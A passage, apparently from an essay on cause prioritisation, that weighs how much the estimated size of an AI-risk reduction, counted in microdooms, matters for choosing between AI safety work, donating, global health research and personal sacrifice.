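Lewis agreed that weak evidence is a problem but preferred to lower the estimate, for instance with a sceptical prior, and then take the result at face value. This is more consistent than also applying a threshold, which would count the same doubt twice.

### Which decisions depend on the size?

A person choosing between two AI safety jobs only needs to know which would reduce the risk more. If one job would reduce it twice as much as the other, it doesn't matter whether the numbers are 1,000 and 500 microdooms or 1 and 0.5.

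Whether someone should do the work or fund it depends heavily on the size of the figure. At Linch's prices, $2 million in donations buys between 0.2 and 2 microdooms. Someone who could donate that much would clearly do more good by doing the work themselves if they would remove 1,000 microdooms. If they would remove only one, the two options are about equally good, and a small difference in talent or salary could make either one better.

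The choice between working on existential risk and global health depends on the size of the effect only when that effect is small or the alternative is unusually good. For a person who could donate $2 million, 1,000 microdooms and one microdoom are both above the break-even of 0.05 to 0.3 microdooms, while 0.01 is below it unless future generations count for a lot. A medical researcher might instead expect to save as many lives as David Nalin, about 500,000, which is equivalent to about 63 microdooms if only people alive now count. That researcher should switch to AI safety if they would remove 1,000 microdooms there, but not if they would remove five. Someone who also counts a vast number of future people might switch in both cases.

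The size also matters for personal sacrifice. Even at 0.1 points, self-interest alone justifies only a limited sacrifice, because almost all of the benefit goes to others. If people value their own lives at $10 million, the figure US policymakers use, a one-in-1,000 cut in the risk of death is worth $10,000 to the person who achieves it, and a microdoom is worth $10.

Suppose that someone could achieve a tenth more by giving up their evenings and weekends for 40 years. At 0.1 percentage points (1,000 microdooms), the extra work would save 800,000 people alive today, and it is hard to think of a private reason that would outweigh that. At five microdooms it would save 4,000, and at 0.05 microdooms it would save 40. Even 40 is a lot of people, but few would expect a friend to give up having children to save 40 strangers when a $200,000 donation would save as many. A person who would make a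 permanent sacrifice for 1,000 microdooms but regret it at five shouldn't make it based on an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of 200.
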